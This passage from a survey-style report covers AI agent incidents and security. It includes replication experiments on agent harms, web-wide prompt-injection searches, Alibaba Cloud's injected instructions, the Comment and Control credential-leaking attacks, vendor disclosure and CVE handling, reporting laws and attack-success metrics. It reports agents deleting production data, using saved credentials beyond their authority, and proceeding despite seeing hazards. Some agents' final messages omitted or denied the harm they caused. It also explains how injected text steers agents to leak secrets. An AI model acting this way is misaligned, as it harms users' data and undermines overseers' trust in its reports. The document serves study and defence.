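That left 244 verified incidents, of which 199 were eligible. An incident was eligible if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and the researchers could reproduce the incident without training a model. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

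Of the 199 incidents, 63 date from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Most of the growth was in incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. These figures count reports, and nobody knows how many agent sessions took place in either year. Wider use of agents would raise the count even if each agent had become safer. Greater press interest would also raise it, as would more vendors publishing failures from their own tests, which supplied 28 of the incidents.

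### What researchers demonstrate and what hurts people

When the catalogue's incidents are split by type of evidence, two groups are similar in size but have almost nothing else in common.

| Evidence | Incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack demonstrated by researchers on a shipped product | 89 | 1 | 76 |
| Harm in the wild (outside tests and demonstrations) | 72 | 62 | 2 |

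The remaining incidents are the 28 from vendors' evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in security companies' threat reports. Data loss was the most common result among the 72 harms in the wild, with 32 cases. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21).

Part of the contrast comes from how people find out about each type of event. A researcher looking for attacks will report attacks. Someone whose database disappears notices at once and may well post about it, but a victim of something like EchoLeak might never know. The two cases of prompt injection are therefore a minimum. The 62 incidents without an attacker are good evidence that accidents cause a lot of real harm, though they don't reliably show that accidents cause 86% of it.

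The Agent Incident Registry has 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered harm. Only 34 of these are failures without an adversary, a smaller share than in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. The most likely reason is that the registry's "in the wild" class includes misuse, while Wang and colleagues leave out agents that served a malicious owner. Their catalogue also draws more heavily on 2026, when reports of accidents grew fastest. Whether most harm occurs without an attacker therefore depends a good deal on which incidents are counted. In both collections, researchers' demonstrations seldom involve a victim.

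### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

News reports often name a cause for an incident. Reports on the Replit deletion blamed the use of one database for both development and the live site. That explanation is plausible, but an error-prone model or a confusing task might have led the agent to do the same damage even if the databases had been separate.

Wang and colleagues treat such an explanation as a claim they can test by experiment. They build two copies of the situation. The *incident condition* contains the hazard that the report blames, and the *matched control* is the same except that it lacks this hazard. They run the same model several times in each copy and compare how often harm occurs:

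effect = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without the hazard)

If the effect is above zero for a given model, the reported cause produces the harm in agents that use that model. The control is essential because some tasks lead to harm even without the suspected cause.

In the Replit rebuild, the agent works offline on a small software project. Its system prompt declares a code freeze, and the user reports that a search for company executives is broken. The project's test command deletes and recreates the table of executives in whatever database it is connected to. In the incident condition, this is the production database, which the project's README mentions. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, but any reasons the agent might have to run them are unchanged.

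Several checks take place before any model is tested. A script that acts recklessly must cause harm in the incident condition and never in the control, and a careful script must cause none. A separate model, from a different vendor than the builder's, reviews whether an agent doing the job normally would encounter the hazard. The build may not add any pressure or prohibition that is not in the incident report. After each session, ordinary software checks the database to determine whether harm occurred.

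The five models tested wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is evidence that the shared database is a cause, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6-sol never deleted the records, and neither did GPT-5.6-luna, even in 60 further sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted them in one session of three, so most of the deletions must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The experiment also does not reconstruct the exact steps that Replit's agent took, because the test command is only one way to damage a shared database.

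### How often the harm came back

The researchers built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents, and ran each of the five models three times in every condition. Each model caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions but at most 1% of control sessions, so almost all the harm depended on the hazard. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions.

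Australia began an investigation in September 2026 because an agent from OpenAI had got into the government's health portals, one of them for Medicare statistics. In a reconstruction of the incident, the browser held a saved sign-in for the restricted part of the portal. In one of the clearest results, the models used that sign-in to enter in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions.

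The situation affected harm rates much more than the choice of model did. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. On the 63 replications that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could complete, it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

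In the study, ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications. This headline figure is much less impressive than it sounds because it combines three stages.

| Stage | Replications reproduced | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with the five models | 57 | 53% |
| Same build, older or weaker models | 23 | 74% |
| Revised builds | 16 | 89% |

In the second stage, the researchers reran replications in which the five models had caused no harm, this time using less capable models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer. When a less capable model reproduces the harm, it suggests that the report describes an error that current models no longer make.

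In the third stage, they changed the replication itself, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out. The controls received the same changes, so the changes themselves were fair. But they retried only the failed replications, which could only raise the total number of successes.

A replication also counts as reproduced after a single harmful session. Of the 57 in the main runs, 32 passed the study's statistical test for a difference between the two conditions. The 18% to 33% range describes how the five models behave better than the 89% figure does.

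### Old injections and malicious add-ons

Twelve of the replications rebuild known prompt injections against shipped products, including EchoLeak. The five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so in most cases the models read it but did not follow it. EchoLeak never worked in these tests, even after revision, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called the injected requests attacks and refused them. However, the tests used a fixed set of published attacks, and a real attacker can write new ones.

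Replications without an attacker caused more harm than replications of prompt injection on all five models, as Wang and colleagues emphasise. But this does not hold for attacks in general. Malicious or altered add-ons caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than any other cause. When all replications with an attacker are pooled, they were more harmful than those without one for three of the five models. An agent that resists instructions in a stranger's email may still run a malicious skill's installer because its user asked for the skill.

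### Why the agents took the harmful step

A matched control can show that a hazard matters without showing why an agent ran into it. To find out why, the researchers took 208 harmful sessions and stopped each one just before its first harmful step. They had the same model choose that step again five times with nothing changed, then repeated this with one edit at a time, such as removing the request that led to the step or adding a warning about the hazard. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it cut the harm rate by at least half and neutral text of the same length did not.

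| What the edits revealed | Sessions out of 208 |
|---|---|
| The task asked for the step or pressed for it | 63 |
| The agent had never seen the hazard | 53 |
| The agent needed its user to repeat a rule | 32 |
| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 |
| A rare slip that the model seldom repeated | 14 |

A session can have several causes. At least one edit worked in 118 sessions. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the step or the agent had not seen the hazard. The researchers conclude that agents mostly do what their task asks and miss an ordinary danger.

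This explanation fits the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasonably well, but it fits the others less well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the hazard and proceeded anyway in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49. Keeping the agent informed would not have been enough to prevent the harm in those sessions.

The study sets aside the agents' own explanations, and its figures support that decision. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. What agents write before acting is only slightly more helpful. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tool output had shown the hazard, but the agent never named it as a hazard before acting.

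### What a replication cannot settle

Few reports name the model that was running, and fewer give its system prompt or the earlier conversation. The replications fill these gaps with neutral defaults. A successful replication shows that the reported cause can produce the harm today in the models tested, but confirming that it caused the original incident would require the company's logs.

A failed replication is even less conclusive. Twelve incidents were never reproduced at any stage. Seven of these involve deletions or cloud operations, and their reports describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The missing context may have made the command seem sensible. Of the 51 replications that failed in the main runs, eleven lacked a detail of the product, such as whether its chat window displays images. A failed replication therefore doesn't refute a report, but it is a reason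 to ask for better records.

Some incidents are too large to rebuild in full. For the Hugging Face break-in, the researchers tested only the first step, in which agents with impossible tasks began to use a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 agents and withheld a necessary key from half of them. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only site, none of 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running. These results support the account of how the agents began to coordinate, but the researchers did not test the break-in itself because it depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

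Nearly all the tests also ran in simulated environments with a simple agent program written for the study. The researchers re-created ten of the destructive incidents in two real products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both products deleted the iCloud documents every time but caused no harm in the other nine incidents. In the Replit test, both stopped to ask for permission.

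Whether an incident repeats in a test can also depend on which AI system rebuilds it. A second system rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, and the two sets agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, so they are more trustworthy than the result for any single incident.

Careful testing cannot correct a skewed sample. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the eligible incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size and openness of each company's user base. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals also include incidents from the companies' own evaluations, so a vendor that tested less and published nothing would look safer.

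### Injections on the public web

Incident records seldom include attacks that fail or go unnoticed. Another way to look for attackers is to search for the instructions they leave behind.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so they checked the results and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 pages in every million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

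Website operators, not criminals, were responsible for most of these injections. They placed 81% of those found in the main search on their own sites. About 4,000 of all the injections were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the cases, and the most common is only a request for random numbers.

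The researchers also tested whether models comply with such text. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google carried out a similar search and reported in April 2026 that it had found mainly pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections were crude attempts to steal data or delete files, and Google saw no sign that attackers had adopted the better methods that researchers had published. Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase may be from a very small base.

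Security companies describe the threat in stronger terms. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, calls injection "actively weaponized" and lists 22 techniques found on real sites. Its main example is a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against a deployed ad checker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The same month, Proofpoint reported that criminals were selling injection tools on closed forums. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) gives prices from about $150 a month.

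All three companies sell protection against such attacks. Their findings are probably genuine, since Google and the academic researchers found similar material, but the companies count attempts. Their counts do not show whether any agent obeyed the malicious instructions found on pages or whether the tools for sale work.

These searches also look only for familiar phrases on public pages, so they would have missed the EchoLeak email. A competent attacker would leave little for a phrase search to find. The small number of known victims could mean that most injections fail, that the successful ones go unnoticed, or some of both. The low compliance rates suggest that most of the crude injections these searches can find do fail, but they are weak evidence about skilled attacks on chosen targets.

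### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer found injected instructions in Alibaba Cloud's replies in December 2026. The developer's agent was using the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal work, some requests began to return errors. Some of the replies contained a long English text addressed to the agent and presented as a technical requirement.

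The text contained instructions for the agent to send back information that the cloud requests did not need. The agent was to report the computer's login name, the user's email address from git, the public IP address and the location of the project's code, along with its own model, task, instructions and available tools.

The developer checked whether someone had tampered with the connection. The replies came with a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, and they also appeared in a different program, but only when it identified itself as the official tool. These checks suggest that the replies originated on Alibaba's servers, although the evidence comes from one person's machine and another user could not reproduce the behaviour.

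Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the text was its own. It said a high rate of requests from an agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. But the developer had also received the text after a single request, which the company has not explained.

The purpose resembles that of the roughly 3,000 bot-identifying injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, but the sender is in a very different position. An agent can avoid unfamiliar websites, but one that manages servers at Alibaba Cloud has to read Alibaba Cloud's replies, and it may hold the keys to the user's account at the time. A developer who treats only strangers' text as untrusted would have missed this.

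Nothing published so far shows that any agent sent the requested data, and the company has not said whether it received any. It has promised to stop writing such measures as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of malicious use.

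## What do vendors do when a flaw is reported to them?

Alibaba Cloud explained its hidden prompts only after a developer found them. More often, a researcher reports a flaw privately, and the vendor decides how to fix it and what to tell customers. Makers of conventional software routinely check that the report falls within their policy, reproduce the flaw, rate its severity, pay any bounty and write a fix. They then obtain a CVE identifier and publish an advisory.

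Anthropic followed much of this routine for a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that an attacker could take over some public repositories just by opening an issue, mainly because a permission check could be bypassed. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic fixed the bypass within four days of RyotaK's report in January and added further protections during the spring. It rated the severity of the issues 7.8 out of 10 and paid a bounty. The fixes are in version 1.0.94.

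Anthropic also had a strong reason to hurry. Its own repository for the action used the same workflow, and an attacker could have spread malicious code from there to every project that used the action.

### Comment and Control

Prompt injection fits the routine less well. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with research help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on three coding agents that run on GitHub. Instructions placed in pull request titles, issues and comments led each agent to reveal credentials from the server it ran on. The agents published the credentials through GitHub, so the attacker needed no server to collect them.

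According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the Anthropic and Google agents started automatically when the text arrived, while Copilot started only after someone assigned it the issue. Guan's team reported the attacks to each company, as Anthropic requests in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* when someone finds a flaw in several AI services. All three companies eventually confirmed the findings and paid for them.

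| Vendor and product | Assessment | Bounty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | $100 | Blocked one tool and updated a warning in the documentation |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | Confirmed | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub (owned by Microsoft), Copilot Agent | Known architectural limitation | $500 | Announced plans for stronger controls on GitHub Actions |

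Anthropic received its report in October 2025 through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic then asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens, and Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the $100.

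Anthropic warns in the documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Anthropic also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve workflows from outside contributors before they run. The advice is sound, but it greatly limits the tool's usefulness, because a project most needs a security review when the change comes from a stranger.

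The software fix was small. Guan told SecurityWeek that an adapted version of the attack would still work in principle against Anthropic's tool, because the agent kept tools it did not need for a security review. He had not tried a full bypass after the fix. Google's agent also kept all its tools, and its new protection depends on the model following one set of instructions over another.

GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but later reopened the report and paid in March 2026. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that Copilot Agent already had three protections outside the model: a filter on the settings it could read, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall. Guan got past all three. GitHub's security plans, also published in March 2026, include a firewall for outgoing traffic from GitHub Actions and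 limits on which jobs can use a secret.

### Reproducing, rating and paying

"Could not reproduce" is a weaker reason to close a report about an agent than a report about ordinary software, because the model may have acted differently on that attempt. Bugcrowd gave this reason when it first closed Uzonyi's report about ChatGPT. Researchers can help by reporting how many of their attempts succeeded.

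CVSS severity ratings measure what an attacker could do and how difficult the attack is, but they have no separate field for how often a model follows an attacker's instructions. Scorers have to account for this when they judge difficulty, and their judgments differed widely for the Claude Code flaw CVE-2026-54316.

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found four with their own severity ratings for AI flaws. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. Google estimates impact and probability separately, which makes it easier to rate a damaging attack that doesn't always work.

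Bounties usually rise with severity, so Anthropic's $100 is surprisingly low for a flaw rated 9.4. A general discount for AI flaws does not explain it. Of the 33 bounty programmes in the study that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 offered the same as for conventional flaws, nine offered more at most severity levels and four offered less.

### The missing advisories

When Guan published, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE or issued an advisory. The main argument for an advisory is that it would alert people who use old versions. A GitHub workflow can refer to an action by a moving label, which fetches the latest release, or pin one exact version. Pinning protects a project if someone later slips malicious code into the action, but it also keeps the project on old code until its owner has a reason to update. The Next Web points out that vulnerability scanners will not flag a flaw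 that has no CVE.

Anthropic is aware of this problem. In an advisory for a different flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, reproduced in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), it told users of the moving labels that they "will have received this fix already", so the notice was mainly useful to people who had pinned a version. People who had pinned a version of Claude Code Security Review received no such notice.

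The vendors' reasons must be inferred from their replies. GitHub regarded the weakness as a consequence of the product's design, so there would be no faulty version to list. Anthropic's documentation limits its tool to trusted pull requests, so an attack by a stranger falls outside the supported use. The Next Web adds that the industry has no established framework for disclosing such flaws because mitigations are only partial.

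That last point is the most persuasive, because an advisory normally tells people which version is safe, and if Guan is right, a skilled attacker could still have hijacked the repaired tools. But an advisory can also warn that no complete fix exists and list precautions. Anthropic had already written suitable precautions and put them in the documentation, where someone who had installed the tool months earlier had little reason to look.

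Anthropic is stricter about flaws that it finds in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is a separate policy for these flaws and generally excludes reports from outside researchers. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a 90-day window for publication and a 45-day wait after a patch, although he thinks the exceptions make the real deadline unclear. Guan published about six months after reporting to Anthropic.

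There appears to be no CVE or advisory for Comment and Control itself, although Anthropic and Google have since published records for other flaws in related products. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the record for the Gemini CLI settings-file flaw, credits Elad Meged and Devansh Batham, not Guan's team. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), published on 16 July, covers the flaw in Anthropic's advisory about Claude Code's GitHub Action. That flaw also involved settings files in a pull request, and Anthropic credits a different researcher.

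### What 264 vendors accept

Three large vendors at least had a channel for Guan's report. Piao and colleagues studied how common such channels are. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. Their data run to August 2025.

The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%, though about a quarter of those 96 published some general security information. Another 40% of the full sample ran a bounty programme, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

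The policies that mention AI differ on which kinds of flaws they accept. The researchers recorded each kind that a policy explicitly accepted or excluded.

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
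| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented statements) | 1 | 6 |

Policies exclude jailbreaking and hallucination at the highest rates. A larger number of policies exclude harmful output, but nearly as many accept it. The numbers are small, and a policy that doesn't mention a flaw may still cover it under general terms.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. The most common were that a flaw had no demonstrable impact on security (eight vendors) or was expected model behavior (seven). Five cited poor reproducibility. OpenAI argued that model-safety problems "cannot be fixed directly", while GitHub accepted some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. Google noted in its policy on jailbreaks that they affect only the user's own session, a reason that does not apply to indirect prompt injection.

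How a researcher describes a flaw can therefore affect how the vendor responds. Policies accepted 91% of the flaws they defined by the result, such as reading another customer's data, but 71% of those they called prompt injection. Guan's attacks fit both descriptions. Piao and colleagues set out the case for judging flaws by their results, which is that a vendor should pay to fix a flaw that leaks sensitive data whether the cause was a SQL injection or a prompt injection.

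### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 companies into three profiles. The 46 *proactive* vendors (17%) explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, encourage such reports and give researchers guidance. Another 29 add AI to their existing lists of products or flaws without much explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, offer an unpaid channel outside the main programme.

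The 115 *silent* vendors (44%) accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI. Some fix AI flaws anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy never mentioned AI. In 49 cases the vendor's bounty platform had added an AI category to its reporting form, but researchers could not tell from this whether the vendor would accept such a report.

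The remaining 103 vendors (39%) are classed as *restrictive*. Only seven of them, including Tripadvisor, explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of these may be young firms that have not set one up. Neither group gives researchers a way to report AI flaws, but an email address for reports would solve much of the problem for the 96.

The profiles measure how vendors invite reports, but Comment and Control shows that this predicts little about whether they publish advisories. Anthropic and Google were among the nine vendors in the study that most encouraged reports, but neither had issued an advisory when Guan published.

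### Changes to bounty programmes in 2026

OpenAI has since moved well beyond its position in the study. According to Blockchain News, it announced a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 to run alongside its security programme. The new programme covers issues that pose a meaningful risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", such as third-party text that can reliably hijack a user's agent or make it leak data. Staff can move a report between the two programmes, so researchers do not have to decide which one fits.

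People can disagree about what "reliably" means. An attack that works once in twenty attempts may not count as reliable, even though an attacker could easily send twenty emails.

In May 2026 Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and directed researchers to its bug bounty, which covers infrastructure and code. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and Anthropic provides an email address for reporting those.

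Anthropic runs a separate bounty for model safety, but researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lists what participants may make public, including the existence of the programme. The arrangement may encourage people to share dangerous findings safely, but outsiders may never learn about some of the flaws or whether Anthropic fixed them.

The study describes Google's and Microsoft's written policies as of 2025. Google had a dedicated channel for abuse risks, and Microsoft had revised its AI terms more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust rewards. Their handling of Guan's reports in 2026 suggests that both will pay for reports of indirect prompt injection that exposes credentials. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid even though it classified the problem as a design limitation.

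### When a CVE fits an AI flaw

The CVE system was designed around versions of code, so it suits Anthropic's settings-file flaw well. Version 1.0.74 of the action restores the settings from the project's own branch before Claude Code runs, which prevents a stranger's pull request from supplying them. The CVE record classifies the flaw as exposure of sensitive information and command injection, both much older than language models.

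CVE identifiers suit server-side fixes less well because customers have nothing to update, but Microsoft still obtained one for EchoLeak. The identifier still gives researchers a common name for the flaw and customers a record that their data was at risk. They get neither if a vendor repairs a hosted product without requesting a CVE.

Flaws in model behaviour are the hardest to record as fixed, because a vendor may retrain a model or reword a system prompt without giving customers a new version number. Even if the vendor lists dated versions of the model, it can usually promise only that the newer one resists the attack more often, so an entry marked "fixed" would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

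Many agent flaws, including Comment and Control, fall between these cases because they combine a model that can be manipulated with a poorly secured harness. Nobody could issue a patch that stops models from confusing instructions with data, but Anthropic's repair, blocking a tool, was an ordinary software change. Anthropic could have described that change in a CVE record and warned that the wider weakness remained.

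When three separately built agents share the same kind of flaw, they would normally need three CVEs, and no single entry would show the common cause. Piao and colleagues point out that a company building on someone else's model may also receive reports about a model it cannot change. They recommend that the company either forward these reports or tell researchers which model vendor to contact.

Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became authorised to assign CVE numbers on 28 July 2026. It no longer needs another organisation to assign them, as GitHub did for the settings-file flaw. But Anthropic still has to decide that a report describes a vulnerability, and that decision was the obstacle in several of these cases.

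The CVE Program is also adapting to AI through its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is for AI companies whose systems may find more flaws than the existing process can absorb. The pilot deals with AI as a tool for finding vulnerabilities and does not settle how to record a model's own susceptibility to manipulation.

### Legal duties to report

Bounty rules and CVEs are largely voluntary. Four recent laws require some AI or software companies to report, but each covers only certain events.

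| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
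| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules in force since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | An early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours |

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also qualify if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach with a shorter deadline. EchoLeak, Comment and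 Control and the Replit deletion fall far below these thresholds. Most of the actions in Anthropic's October 2026 report on Claude, which the company chose to publish, probably do too.

Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for the largest models adds reporting deadlines, including two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for some other harms. The Act also has reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, but the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Ordinary mail assistants and coding agents are usually not high-risk.

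The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering ordinary agent flaws because it concerns vulnerabilities in products and does not require a catastrophe. But its 24-hour reporting deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability. A researcher's proof of concept does not count, so neither EchoLeak nor Comment and Control would have triggered the deadline on the published evidence. The Act covers cloud services mainly where a product depends on them, which leaves out many assistants that people use only through a website.

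If an agent deletes its user's files by mistake, that also probably doesn't count as an exploited vulnerability, because nobody attacked the agent. If an assistant exposes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may separately require the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach. This requirement could apply to a leak such as ChatGPT's in March 2023, but not to a demonstration in which researchers steal only their own test data.

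From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy and, once a security update is available, to publish a description of the vulnerability, the affected products and its severity. That could oblige a vendor to announce a repair like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code Security Review, if the tool counts as a commercial product. But a vendor that calls a weakness a design limitation and changes only its documentation may still not have to publish anything, because the duty to publish depends on a security update.

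## How is an agent's resistance to attack measured before and after release?

Vendors and outside testers measure an agent's overall resistance to attack by attacking it many times and publishing an *attack success rate*, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, tasks or attackers. The choice of denominator can change the result enormously.

### Attempts, tasks and attackers

A vendor could truthfully publish three different attack success rates from the same test, depending on whether it counts attempts, attackers or tasks. Suppose 100 people test a mail assistant on ten tasks, each making 100 attempts to hijack it, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. If those successes came from 20 people and affected five of the tasks, the rate is 1% per attempt, 20% per attacker and 50% per task.

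An attack's success rate per attempt is hard to interpret without knowing how many times an attacker can try. If attempts are independent, a 1% rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, by the formula given earlier.

Attempts are often not independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If one task in 100 is always vulnerable and the rest never are, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, but a hundred attempts on every task will break only that one. Tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show a milder version of this effect. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 17.8% of cases after one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be practically 100%.

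The chance of a successful attack also depends on the attacker's method. Attackers who learn from each failure should do better on later attempts, while those who resend the same message gain less from each repetition. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured the second effect on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It estimates a 99.6% chance of success within ten attempts, falling to 93.6% if the attacker only resends one prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B is far weaker than the models in commercial assistants, so the size of the gap may not carry over to them.

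Instead of using the formula, testers can count the scenarios that resist attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures the attack resistance rate after *k* adaptive attempts, which is the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* attempts succeeds. Eight teams of two AI agents carry out the attacks and adjust them as they go. The rate doesn't assume that attempts are independent, but it still depends on how good the attackers are.

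### Inside a benchmark

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, tests agents that call tools. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask an agent to find the date of a team lunch in the mailbox and add it to a calendar, while one of the emails contains an instruction to forward a sign-in code to a stranger. After the run, software checks separately whether the lunch is in the calendar and whether the stranger received the code.

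The first check gives a score for usefulness and the second a score for security. Testers need both because an agent that refused every request would get a perfect security score without doing any useful work. They also run the tasks without an attack to measure how much the attack reduces the agent's usefulness.

AgentDojo's 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest because they describe older models facing attacks that developers have had two years to study. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that AgentDojo doesn't cover coding or computer use and isn't regularly updated. Other tests have also become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on that model's safety tests, drops two older prompt-injection tests because recent models passed almost everything in them.

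*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, also scores security and usefulness separately. On average, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a fixed set of checks counted 15.4%. By the judge's count, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A small model can score well on security because it tries to follow the attacker's instruction but fails. A low usefulness score would be a warning of this.

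An agent's measured attack success rate can depend more on what counts as success than on who or what judges it. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes 14,560 attacks on an agent program and applies two judging methods to the same runs. The methods give similar rates for complete successes, 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rates rise to 7.6% and 12.6% when partial compliance also counts.

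### Public competitions

A benchmark with fixed attacks cannot measure how well an agent resists new attacks devised by a determined person. For this reason, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs competitions in which members of the public attack agents for prize money.

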